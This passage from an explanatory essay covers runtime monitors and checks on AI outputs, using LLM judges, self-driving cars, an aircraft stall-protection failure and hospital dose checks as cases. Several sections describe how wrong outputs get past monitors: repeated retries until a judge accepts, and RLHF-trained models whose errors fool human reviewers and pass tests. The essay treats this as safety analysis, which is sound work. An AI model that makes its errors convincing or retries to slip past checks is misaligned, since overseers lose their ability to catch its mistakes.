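The calculation depends heavily on the check's mistakes being independent. If the check makes the same mistake on every candidate or on none, the risk stays at 0.05 however many candidates there are. If no two mistakes ever occur together, the risk is kα until it reaches 1, which makes it 0.5 for 10 tries and 1 for 20. Language models used as judges fall between these extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight such judges. Trying the same wrong answer again may therefore add little risk, but asking another judge may also add little protection.

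The assumption that every candidate is bad is pessimistic, because a model that sometimes gets the answer right may produce a correct candidate first. Iyengar gives a formula for this case. If the model is right with probability p, and the check accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

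With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct if the model is right half the time, but only about 15% are if it is right 1% of the time. In this formula, more tries make it more likely that the check accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Retries are most likely to let a wrong answer through when a question is hard for the model, and hard questions also trigger the most retries. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which used unit tests to check code, the model solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives (wrong code that passed the tests) were more likely on the harder tasks that remained. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined answers that an automatic check had accepted. The share they found wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

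### Certifying the whole set

One could make the test stricter for each candidate. With at most 10 tries, an α of 0.005 keeps the total risk at or below 0.05. But this requires a fixed limit on the number of tries, and a stricter test usually rejects more good candidates.

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate instead certify a whole set of actions, without relying on any information the model supplies about its proposal. The probability that the set contains any bad action must be at most α. The model can then retry any number of times, because the gate only lets through actions from that set. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit that holds for every possible model, since every model is restricted to the set and some model would choose a bad action if the set contained one.

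Suppose that any dose of the child's painkiller from 0.08 to 0.12 mg per kilogram is acceptable, and that a scale shows with 95% confidence that the child weighs between 18 and 22 kg. The gate certifies only the doses that are acceptable for every weight in that range. The lower limit comes from the heaviest possible child (0.08 × 22 = 1.76 mg) and the upper limit from the lightest (0.12 × 18 = 2.16 mg). The risk that the set from 1.76 to 2.16 mg contains a wrong dose is at most 5%, however many doses the model proposes. If the child's weight could be anything from 10 to 70 kg, no dose would be acceptable for every weight, so the set would be empty and the gate would use the fallback.

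The original range of 1 to 10 mg fails this standard because it always contains doses that are wrong for the child, so a model that keeps trying varied doses will eventually get a wrong one past the check. A barrier filter does define a suitable set of commands if the state estimate and vehicle model are right.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The model must be unable to bypass the gate or loosen the set through anything it supplies, so a rule that waived the check whenever the model reported high confidence would break the guarantee. The range of possible states must contain the true one as often as stated, whatever the model does. Engineers must also have shown in advance that the certified actions and the fallback together keep the system safe, apart from a small known risk. The proof covers only a single gate, so a system with separate gates for several channels would need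 a new analysis.

Risks also add up over time. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk, the upper limit on the total risk after 100 decisions is 10% plus the risk left over from the engineers' advance analysis. A guarantee on the state estimate that covers the whole run can avoid this accumulation.

Wan and colleagues take as given a definition of the acceptable actions in each state, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Engineers can often calculate these actions for a car near an obstacle, but nobody can do so for every treatment a patient might need. If the definition covers weight but not drowsiness, the certified set for our drowsy child still contains 2 mg. Certifying the set solves the problem of retries, but it doesn't account for properties missing from the definition.

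### Better checks and tighter limits

The detection bound applies to a particular set of readings. Designers can often change what a check reads, so the bound does not make runtime checks hopeless.

Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing video games, along with runtime checks, and then changed the environment so that some programs failed even though every action they took remained valid. In *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board by one. The experimenters then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

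The experimenters kept the *Seaquest* programs fixed and added checks on other statistics already in the records. Adding statistics known to differ after the change reduced the share of missed failures from 52% to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated statistics left it at 50%. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics also reduced it to 4%, so the improvement did not depend on knowing what had changed. The false alarm rates on unchanged runs differed by about two percentage points or less. This is strong evidence that, at least in these tasks, the checks missed failures because of the information they read.

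More information never lowers δ, but a check can still use it badly. When Cao and colleagues told agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed no failures but also raised an alarm on 99.8% of the unchanged runs.

Tighter limits can also help when wrong values are more extreme than correct ones. A decimal slip turns the ward's doses into 20, 40, 70 and 90 mg, so an upper limit of 10 mg catches every one. If the model instead orders 7 mg for everyone, rejecting every 7 mg order catches all the mistakes but also blocks a quarter of the correct orders. A children's ward whose patients weigh 10 to 40 kg could use a range of 1 to 4 mg, which would stop the 7 mg order because the choice of ward gives the check some information about weight. That range would still accept 3 mg for the 20 kg child if the model had used the weight of another child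 who weighs 30 kg.

Estimating δ, like counting missed errors, requires auditing accepted orders. The result depends on the mix of mistakes. If half of the wrong orders on our four-patient ward are decimal slips and half use another patient's weight, δ is 0.5. If the model stops making decimal slips but still uses other patients' weights, δ falls to 0.

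## Why improving the model can lower the share of errors caught

When the model on that ward stops making decimal slips, it makes half as many wrong orders, but the share of them caught by a 10 mg upper limit falls from 50% to zero. Patients are no worse off, since the same wrong orders reach them as before. But if the hospital assumes the check still catches half of the errors, it will expect half as many to reach patients as actually do.

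### Coverage depends on the mix of errors

A check's coverage is an average over the kinds of error a model makes, weighted by how often it makes each. Write w for the share of all errors that belong to one kind, and c for the share of that kind that the check catches. Then

coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

A new model can change the mix of errors even if the check is unchanged and still catches the same share of each type. Simple checks usually catch a large share of gross errors, such as impossible values and broken formats, and a small share of subtle ones. Developers also notice gross errors easily, so training often removes them first.

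Suppose a monitor catches 90% of gross errors and 10% of subtle ones. The table compares three models that each produce the same number of outputs.

| | Gross errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 | 82% |
| Fewer gross errors | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Fewer gross errors, more subtle ones | 9 | 20 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 35% |

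The monitor catches a much smaller share of the second model's errors than of the original's, but only about half as many get through, so the system is safer. The third model makes 29 errors, compared with the original's 100, but the number that get through is slightly higher. The monitor misses nine in ten subtle errors and one in ten gross errors, so each additional subtle error cancels the benefit of removing nine gross ones.

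In general, a new model reduces the number of missed errors only if

new errors × (1 − new coverage) < old errors × (1 − old coverage)

If the share of errors caught falls from 75% to 60%, for example, the share missed rises from 25% to 40%. The new model must then make 37.5% fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors the same.

A better model can make a larger number of subtle errors because it attempts cases in which the old one failed visibly. The new model may write a complete order with the wrong dose where the old one wrote something that wasn't a dose. People may also give a better model harder work. But the share of errors caught doesn't always fall. It stays the same if training reduces every kind of error in the same proportion, and it rises if subtle errors fall faster than the others. For example, the 10 mg limit would catch a larger share of errors if the model learned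 to look up the right patient's weight but still misplaced decimal points.

The same check can catch a very different share of errors from one model to another. In Verma's tests of tool calls, a format check would have caught about a third of the wrong calls from Qwen3-8B but none from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, which always got the format right.

A verified guard with a sound state estimate, specification and fallback is less affected by this problem, because it works equally well whichever model it guards. The problem arises with monitors that catch only some hazards, because someone has to estimate how many they catch.

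### One driving controller at five stages of training

Engineers could estimate the accident rate of a self-driving car with a safety monitor by multiplying how often the controller creates a hazard by the share of hazards the monitor misses. This takes far less testing than counting the accidents of the whole vehicle. However, they could reuse the measured share of missed hazards after updating the controller only if the monitor's coverage stayed fixed.

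Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage stays fixed. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning, measured distances with laser pulses (LiDAR). It tracked objects from one scan to the next, estimated their speed relative to the car, and braked when the car was getting too close to an object to stop in time.

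Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers then replayed every run with the monitor. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Without this limit, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never reached the hazard. The limit also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

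These are the results at the default traffic level:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but the monitored car became no safer. Its crash rate rose from 0.120 to 0.125, which could be a rounding effect. At the other three traffic levels, the monitored car clearly got worse, with 14% to 18% more crashes at stage 5 than at stage 2. The largest increase came with twice the usual number of vehicles. There, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when neither had a monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Because coverage had fallen from 75% to 60%, the controller's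 crash rate without the monitor would have had to fall by 37.5% to keep the monitored crash rate the same.

Averaged over the traffic levels, the shortcut of using the stage 2 coverage for the stage 5 controller gives an estimate of 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

Coverage didn't always fall when the controller improved. From stage 1 to stage 2, the controller's crash rate nearly halved while coverage held at 0.76, so the monitored car improved just as much. The controller and coverage both got worse from stage 2 to stage 3, and both improved from stage 3 to stage 4. The evidence for a large drop therefore comes mainly from the last stage of a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues explain the drop by a change in the mix of hazards. This fits the numbers, but the hazards that remained can't be identified from crash rates alone.

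The study shows that improving a controller can lower the share of errors the monitor catches, but it doesn't show how common this is in real vehicles. The simulated car was very immature, and even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. Still, engineers can't assume that an old coverage figure holds for a new controller, so they have to measure it again.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. It probably would, because this training targets the errors the monitor catches. As with the decimal slips, that could still make the system safer, but the monitor would catch few of the remaining errors.

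### Early studies of language models

With language models, the check is often a *reviewer*, a person or second model that judges whether an output is right in its context. Reviewers can catch subtler errors than a range check, but several studies suggest that they too catch a smaller share of errors when the model is better.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text and data. The researchers classified each response as correct, wrong or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and text that was not an answer.

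Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But non-answers had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced many of them. Among models without such tuning, wrong answers became more common as the models grew. This shift resembles the third row of the invented example, because a format check can often reject a non-answer but will pass a wrong answer in the right format.

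People who judged the outputs didn't make up for the change. The only tasks on which they rarely mistook wrong answers for correct ones were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. The study did not include models that use tools or extended reasoning, so it describes an earlier generation of models.

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for automatic detectors. The experiment examined hallucinations (false statements) where the correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. Larger models hallucinated less, but their hallucinations were harder to detect. Larger detectors did better on the outputs of any given model.

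Training can also change how convincing a model's errors are without making the model larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that predicts their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small models before and after RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program.

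Training made the models barely more accurate, but people then accepted a much larger share of their errors. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one type of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The programming experiment most resembles a runtime check, because training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a human judge wrote. Afterward, some wrong programs passed all of the judge's tests.

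In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the story results. The reward model was never given the stories, and the model in training was given excerpts so short that it could not have answered about 86% to 88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance to learn the right answers but could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the two story experiments and did not use human judges.

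The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, since it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun it with full descriptions. Wen and colleagues' work is therefore reasonable evidence that errors can become more convincing when training rewards answers that look right and the model can't learn which answers are right, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

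### Newer models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers had 15 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without an answer key. To measure how many errors the judges caught, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once. This makes it less likely that stronger models' errors were harder to spot merely because they came from harder problems.

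Judges caught a smaller share of the stronger models' errors. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family and may share some errors, but the pattern held for nearly all judges and in all three subjects.

This may be because the models' solutions contained different kinds of errors. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong conclusion.

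At those two rates, the share of errors the judge missed rose from 32% to 83%. Fewer errors would get past the judge only if the stronger model made less than 39% as many as the weaker one. A stronger model can still produce a higher share of correct solutions after filtering. When GPT-4o filtered two Gemma models' solutions to a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger model's lead in that share shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

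Using a stronger judge helped on average but made little difference on the hardest problems. It also helped less when the solutions came from strong models.

Evidence about detectors that rely on a model's own uncertainty is less clear. One such measure, *semantic entropy*, is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured it on false claims by four Qwen3 models. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 0.365 to 0.255 for false claims that did not directly follow another false claim, and from 0.264 to 0.167 for those that did. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore flag fewer of the larger model's false claims. But scores on true claims may also have fallen, in which case lowering the threshold could help the detector catch some of the false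 claims it would otherwise miss.

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) provides evidence against the general claim. Its detector, which looks for inconsistencies about key facts, worked about equally well on three sizes of the Phi-3 model, from 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, and slightly better on the larger models in two of three sets of questions.

This evidence is limited because the detector was weak to begin with. On one set, the smallest model hallucinated in 65% of its answers, so random guessing would score about 0.65 on the area under the precision-recall curve, and the detector scored only 0.69. The three model sizes also had broadly similar hallucination rates, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model improves a lot.

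The assumption that training removes gross errors first also has mixed support. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from benchmarks of simple tasks and found that almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. However, an elementary mistake is not always gross enough for a check to catch, because a wrong total for a short sum may still have the right size and format.

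In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) separated the kinds of error more directly. They gave 17 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, programming requests that nobody could fulfill, where the right response was to point out the problem. Some requests were logically or mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package or feature that did not exist.

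The larger models improved most on requests that were obviously wrong. On the impossible requests, models with at most 7 billion parameters wrote baseless code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. On the requests for nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The models also caught 86% of misspelled package names but invented code for 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones.

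However, stronger models also warned more often that a package might not exist before writing the code anyway, which can alert a reviewer. Dasu and colleagues recommend having a program look up each package name in the official registry. This catches a nonexistent package however convincing the surrounding code is.

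## Driving and flight plans that avoid collisions and are still wrong

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has a much lower crash rate than human drivers. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it nevertheless recalled its driving software for passing stopped school buses, entering closed freeway lanes and driving into floodwater. (Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where they drive.)

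Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates the car's path and a separate layer of onboard software that verifies the path at runtime. The model also supplies signals for this verification, so a mistake in how it perceives the road could affect both the path and the check. Waymo does not call the layer a Simplex monitor or list its tests, and the layer may be stricter than a collision envelope. But a simple envelope, which tests only whether the car could still stop in time, is still a useful comparison. As before, we assume that the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second.

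### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The software has a feature that keeps the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While yielding to a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

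The feature already existed, but the fault appeared only with a release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo doesn't say whether the new predictions were better overall. They may well have been, but tests of the feature with the old predictions no longer showed how it would behave.

In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the company updated every car between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but a lawyer for the Austin school district wrote that one car passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025).

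A collision envelope would monitor the car's speed, its distance from the bus and from any people its sensors detect, and the distance it needs to stop. At 5 mph, the car can stop in about 40 cm. If the lane beside the bus is empty, all of these stay normal as the car drives past. Waymo points out in the filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people and collisions remained fully functional throughout. Those sensors help protect a child already in view, but they would not trigger a stop when the car's path was clear.

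The bus's flashing lights and stop arm would have revealed the error. They warn drivers about children they can't see yet, such as one about to walk out from behind the bus. A car passing at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop. If a child steps out 5 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, although it was within its envelope a moment earlier. A designer could calculate the envelope as if a child were hidden beside every large vehicle. The car would then pass the bus slowly, which is safer but still illegal.

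In this case, the software had probably detected the signals, because the car was already yielding to the bus. A fairly simple rule might therefore have caught the mistake: the car must not move while the software detects a school bus with its signals on. Waymo's fix was similar. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

The same rule would have failed on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still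 out. A rule about active signals has no effect once the system has accepted that there are none. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The Austin school district counted 24 violations by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News). In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

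Both statements can be true. Many of the later incidents may have happened before March, and police do not issue a citation for every violation. The faulty release was also in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update was much longer, so most of the incidents the regulator counted could fall in the later period even if the cars were making the mistake less often. The regulator's query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but the January incident shows that fixing one cause of the violations did not remove all of them.

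### Closed freeway lanes

Real cars have also driven onto closed roads, like the invented car described earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

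Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the filing, Waymo attributes the Phoenix events only to the failure to recognize the signs. For the Bay Area events, it lists both causes, joined by "and/or", without saying which applied to each of the seven cars. One passenger there told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", so its driving may have given some warning.

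An envelope check on distance, speed and braking margin would show normal values in an empty closed lane, as it did for the invented car. A closed lane can easily have fewer vehicles than the open lanes beside it, so a check that measured only room to stop might even rate the closed lane as safer. The second cause is particularly hard for such a check to catch, because the software entered some closures while trying to avoid a hazard.

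Once inside, the car could meet a worker stepping out from behind a truck, or a stretch with no road surface. The envelope would respond only when the sensors detected the danger, which might be too late at freeway speed.

Checking the plan against a rule not to enter closed lanes would have revealed the error, but the best source of information about the closure depends on the cause. If the software recognized the cones but gave priority to something else, the check could have used the software's own picture of the road. If the software did not recognize them, the check would have needed another source. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the road authority could have supplied a list.

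Waymo addressed both causes. On June 16 it began updating the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote workers more ways to help a car that entered one. Waymo had restricted freeway rides after the May events and began resuming them on June 25.

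Even after the improvements, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said that none of them caused a collision or an injury. The total number of freeway trips in each period isn't public, so it's unclear from these counts whether the June update made such incidents less frequent.

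Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Highway 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. An envelope check would treat this as ordinary overtaking with enough room, because it does not account for why the police were driving slowly.

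Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In California, it was the second time that year that Waymo had halted them over safety problems. On November 30, Waymo issued a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, which works whether or not the software can recognize a closure, but passengers also lose every freeway trip that would have gone well. A second recall that day concerned cars that stopped when police officers signaled by hand but then moved again when they should have waited, as had happened with the school buses.

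### A flooded road

In the previous cases, the software either missed the problem or prioritized something else. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water ahead that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car needed to stop or take another route.

Slowing down makes every quantity in a collision envelope look better. If a car slows from 40 to 20 mph, the distance it needs to stop falls from about 27 m to 7 m, so its braking margin grows as it approaches the water. But the calculation assumes dry brakes and tires that grip the road. Waymo warns in the filing that a car can lose control in deep water, which would make the calculated margin unreliable. An estimate of the water's depth would have revealed the mistake, as would a rule that treated water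 of unknown depth as a wall.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction relies on weather information and maps instead of the judgment that had failed. In May the final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Waymo's post on its driving model gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lanes may be physically clear but the car should turn around or go another way. Waymo added a model that uses general knowledge to interpret camera images, partly to handle such scenes.

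### The crash record

These failures occur despite a very good crash record. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company puts the difference at 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

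Waymo has an interest in that comparison, but an independent study found a difference in the same direction. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The crash record and the recalls are compatible because a car can drive wrongly without crashing. A car that illegally passes a school bus when no child steps out does not add to the number of crashes. These situations are also rare. Fortune reported that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November amount to fewer than one for every 250,000 rides. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many rides never use a freeway.

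The crash figures are good evidence that these mistakes had not made the cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. They tell us little about school buses or construction zones, because a car could handle a rare situation badly every time with little effect on an average over 270 million miles. Software faults can also recur across a whole fleet, as when seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day.

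The figures also don't separate the contribution of Waymo's runtime check from that of its driving model. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, argues that the model alone would not be safe enough. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering could not meet Waymo's safety standard. Some of Waymo's competitors are developing such systems, so his view is not neutral. It is still a reasonable case for keeping guards against collisions, even if they don't help at a school bus.

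### Lufthansa flight 1829

Envelope protection can also cause trouble by acting when it should not. On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, when its stall protection pushed the nose down, according to an interim report by German accident investigators (BFU, 2015).

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its *angle of attack* (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) gets too large. Three small vanes on the A321 measure this angle, and the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a threshold. About eight minutes after takeoff, at around 19,500 feet, two of the three vanes froze in place and kept reading about 4.5°.

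A range check would accept that reading because it is a normal angle that the vanes had just measured. A rate-of-change check would accept it too, because a frozen reading never jumps. The reading became dangerous because the threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the threshold had fallen to 4.2°, which was 0.3° below the computers' value, so the protection activated at once.

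The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose kept dropping and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing some 4,000 feet. The commander then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The third vane was working correctly, but as long as units 1 and 2 appeared healthy, the computers based their calculations on those two alone. They used the third only to look for faults, by comparing each reading with the average of all three and rejecting any that was too far from it.

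This method works when one vane fails, but it treats the correct vane as the faulty one when two fail in the same way. Suppose the frozen vanes read 4.5° and the correct one reads 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so the frozen readings are each 1° away from it and the correct reading is 2° away. Whatever the true angle, the correct reading is twice as far from the average as each frozen one. About a minute after the protection activated, the gap became large enough that the computers rejected the correct vane.

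Other instruments could have exposed the error. In steady air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. During the descent, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon and the aircraft was falling by 4,000 feet per minute. At its speed, that put the flight path about 5.5° below the horizon, so the true angle of attack was probably near 2°, well below both the frozen 4.5° reading and the threshold.

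The faulty verdict also misled the people trying to fix the problem. A failure message on board identified the third angle-of-attack reading, and technicians on the ground initially suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then checked the readings from all three vanes and realized the other two might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, about 55 minutes after the dive began, the flight computers switched to a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally and landed safely.

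A month later, the manufacturer told pilots to respond to this failure by switching off two of the three units, which disables the protection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the procedure mandatory the next day. It replaced that emergency order with *Navigation* (2015), a directive on replacing the angle-of-attack sensors.

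## Clinical advice within accepted limits that is wrong for the patient

Hospital software can usually check a dose against more than a fixed range. It may also use the patient's age, weight, allergies and diagnoses, so it could stop the 7 mg order for a child who needs 2 mg. Laboratories compare a new result with the same patient's previous one. These checks catch many errors, but they work only if there is an order or result to test and the record belongs to the right patient.

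### Drug orders and infusion pumps

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks it against a *medication knowledge base*, a commercial database of rules about drugs. The software can warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic to the drug, or that the drug interacts with another drug or is dangerous for someone of the patient's age or with their diagnosis. Each hospital chooses which warnings its staff see.

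*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those choices matter. It used a test from the Leapfrog Group, a US patient safety organization, in which staff enter unsafe orders for fictitious patients and record any warnings. With every warning turned on, the Medi-Span knowledge base caught 94% of the unsafe orders. Hospitals using the same product caught 65.7% on average in 2018, with individual hospitals ranging from 24% to 100%.

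| Problem with the order | Caught with all warnings on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicates another drug | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
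| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |

Hospitals did worst on diagnosis and age, although the product had the necessary rules. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so Co and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how each hospital configured the product. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and the company benefits from that conclusion. The data are also old, and more recent scores for hospitals in general are about 75%.

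The score does not count false alarms, so a system that warned about every order would get 100%. Hospitals probably turn off many warnings because staff get tired of irrelevant ones.

The test also has no category for three serious errors:

- **The wrong patient.** If a doctor opens the wrong chart and orders a normal dose of a blood pressure drug, the software compares the order with the wrong person's age, allergies and diagnoses. It will often find nothing unusual.
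- **The wrong indication.** The software can warn that a diagnosis makes a drug dangerous. But none of the Medi-Span modules that Co and colleagues list tests whether the patient needs the drug at all.
- **A needed drug that nobody ordered.** The software runs its tests when someone enters an order, so a missing order triggers nothing.

A hospital's coverage of all its ordering errors is therefore probably lower than its score on the test.

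Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, add another check at the bedside. Many contain a *drug library*, a list of drugs with limits on the concentration and rate of each. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but the pump will not run beyond a hard limit. These limits catch a rate typed with an extra zero, but the pump cannot identify the liquid in the bag. If a nurse hangs one drug and selects another on the screen, the pump applies the limits for the selected drug, and a normal rate for that drug may be dangerous for the one in the bag.

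### Automatic release of laboratory results

Blood tests supply much of the information that doctors and software use to choose a treatment. Many laboratories use *autoverification*, in which software releases routine results without anyone looking at them. The software holds a result for review if it is outside set limits, has changed too much since the patient's last test, or is inconsistent with another result, or if the analyzer reported a problem. The Croatian guidelines in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require a person to validate any result critical enough to need urgent attention.

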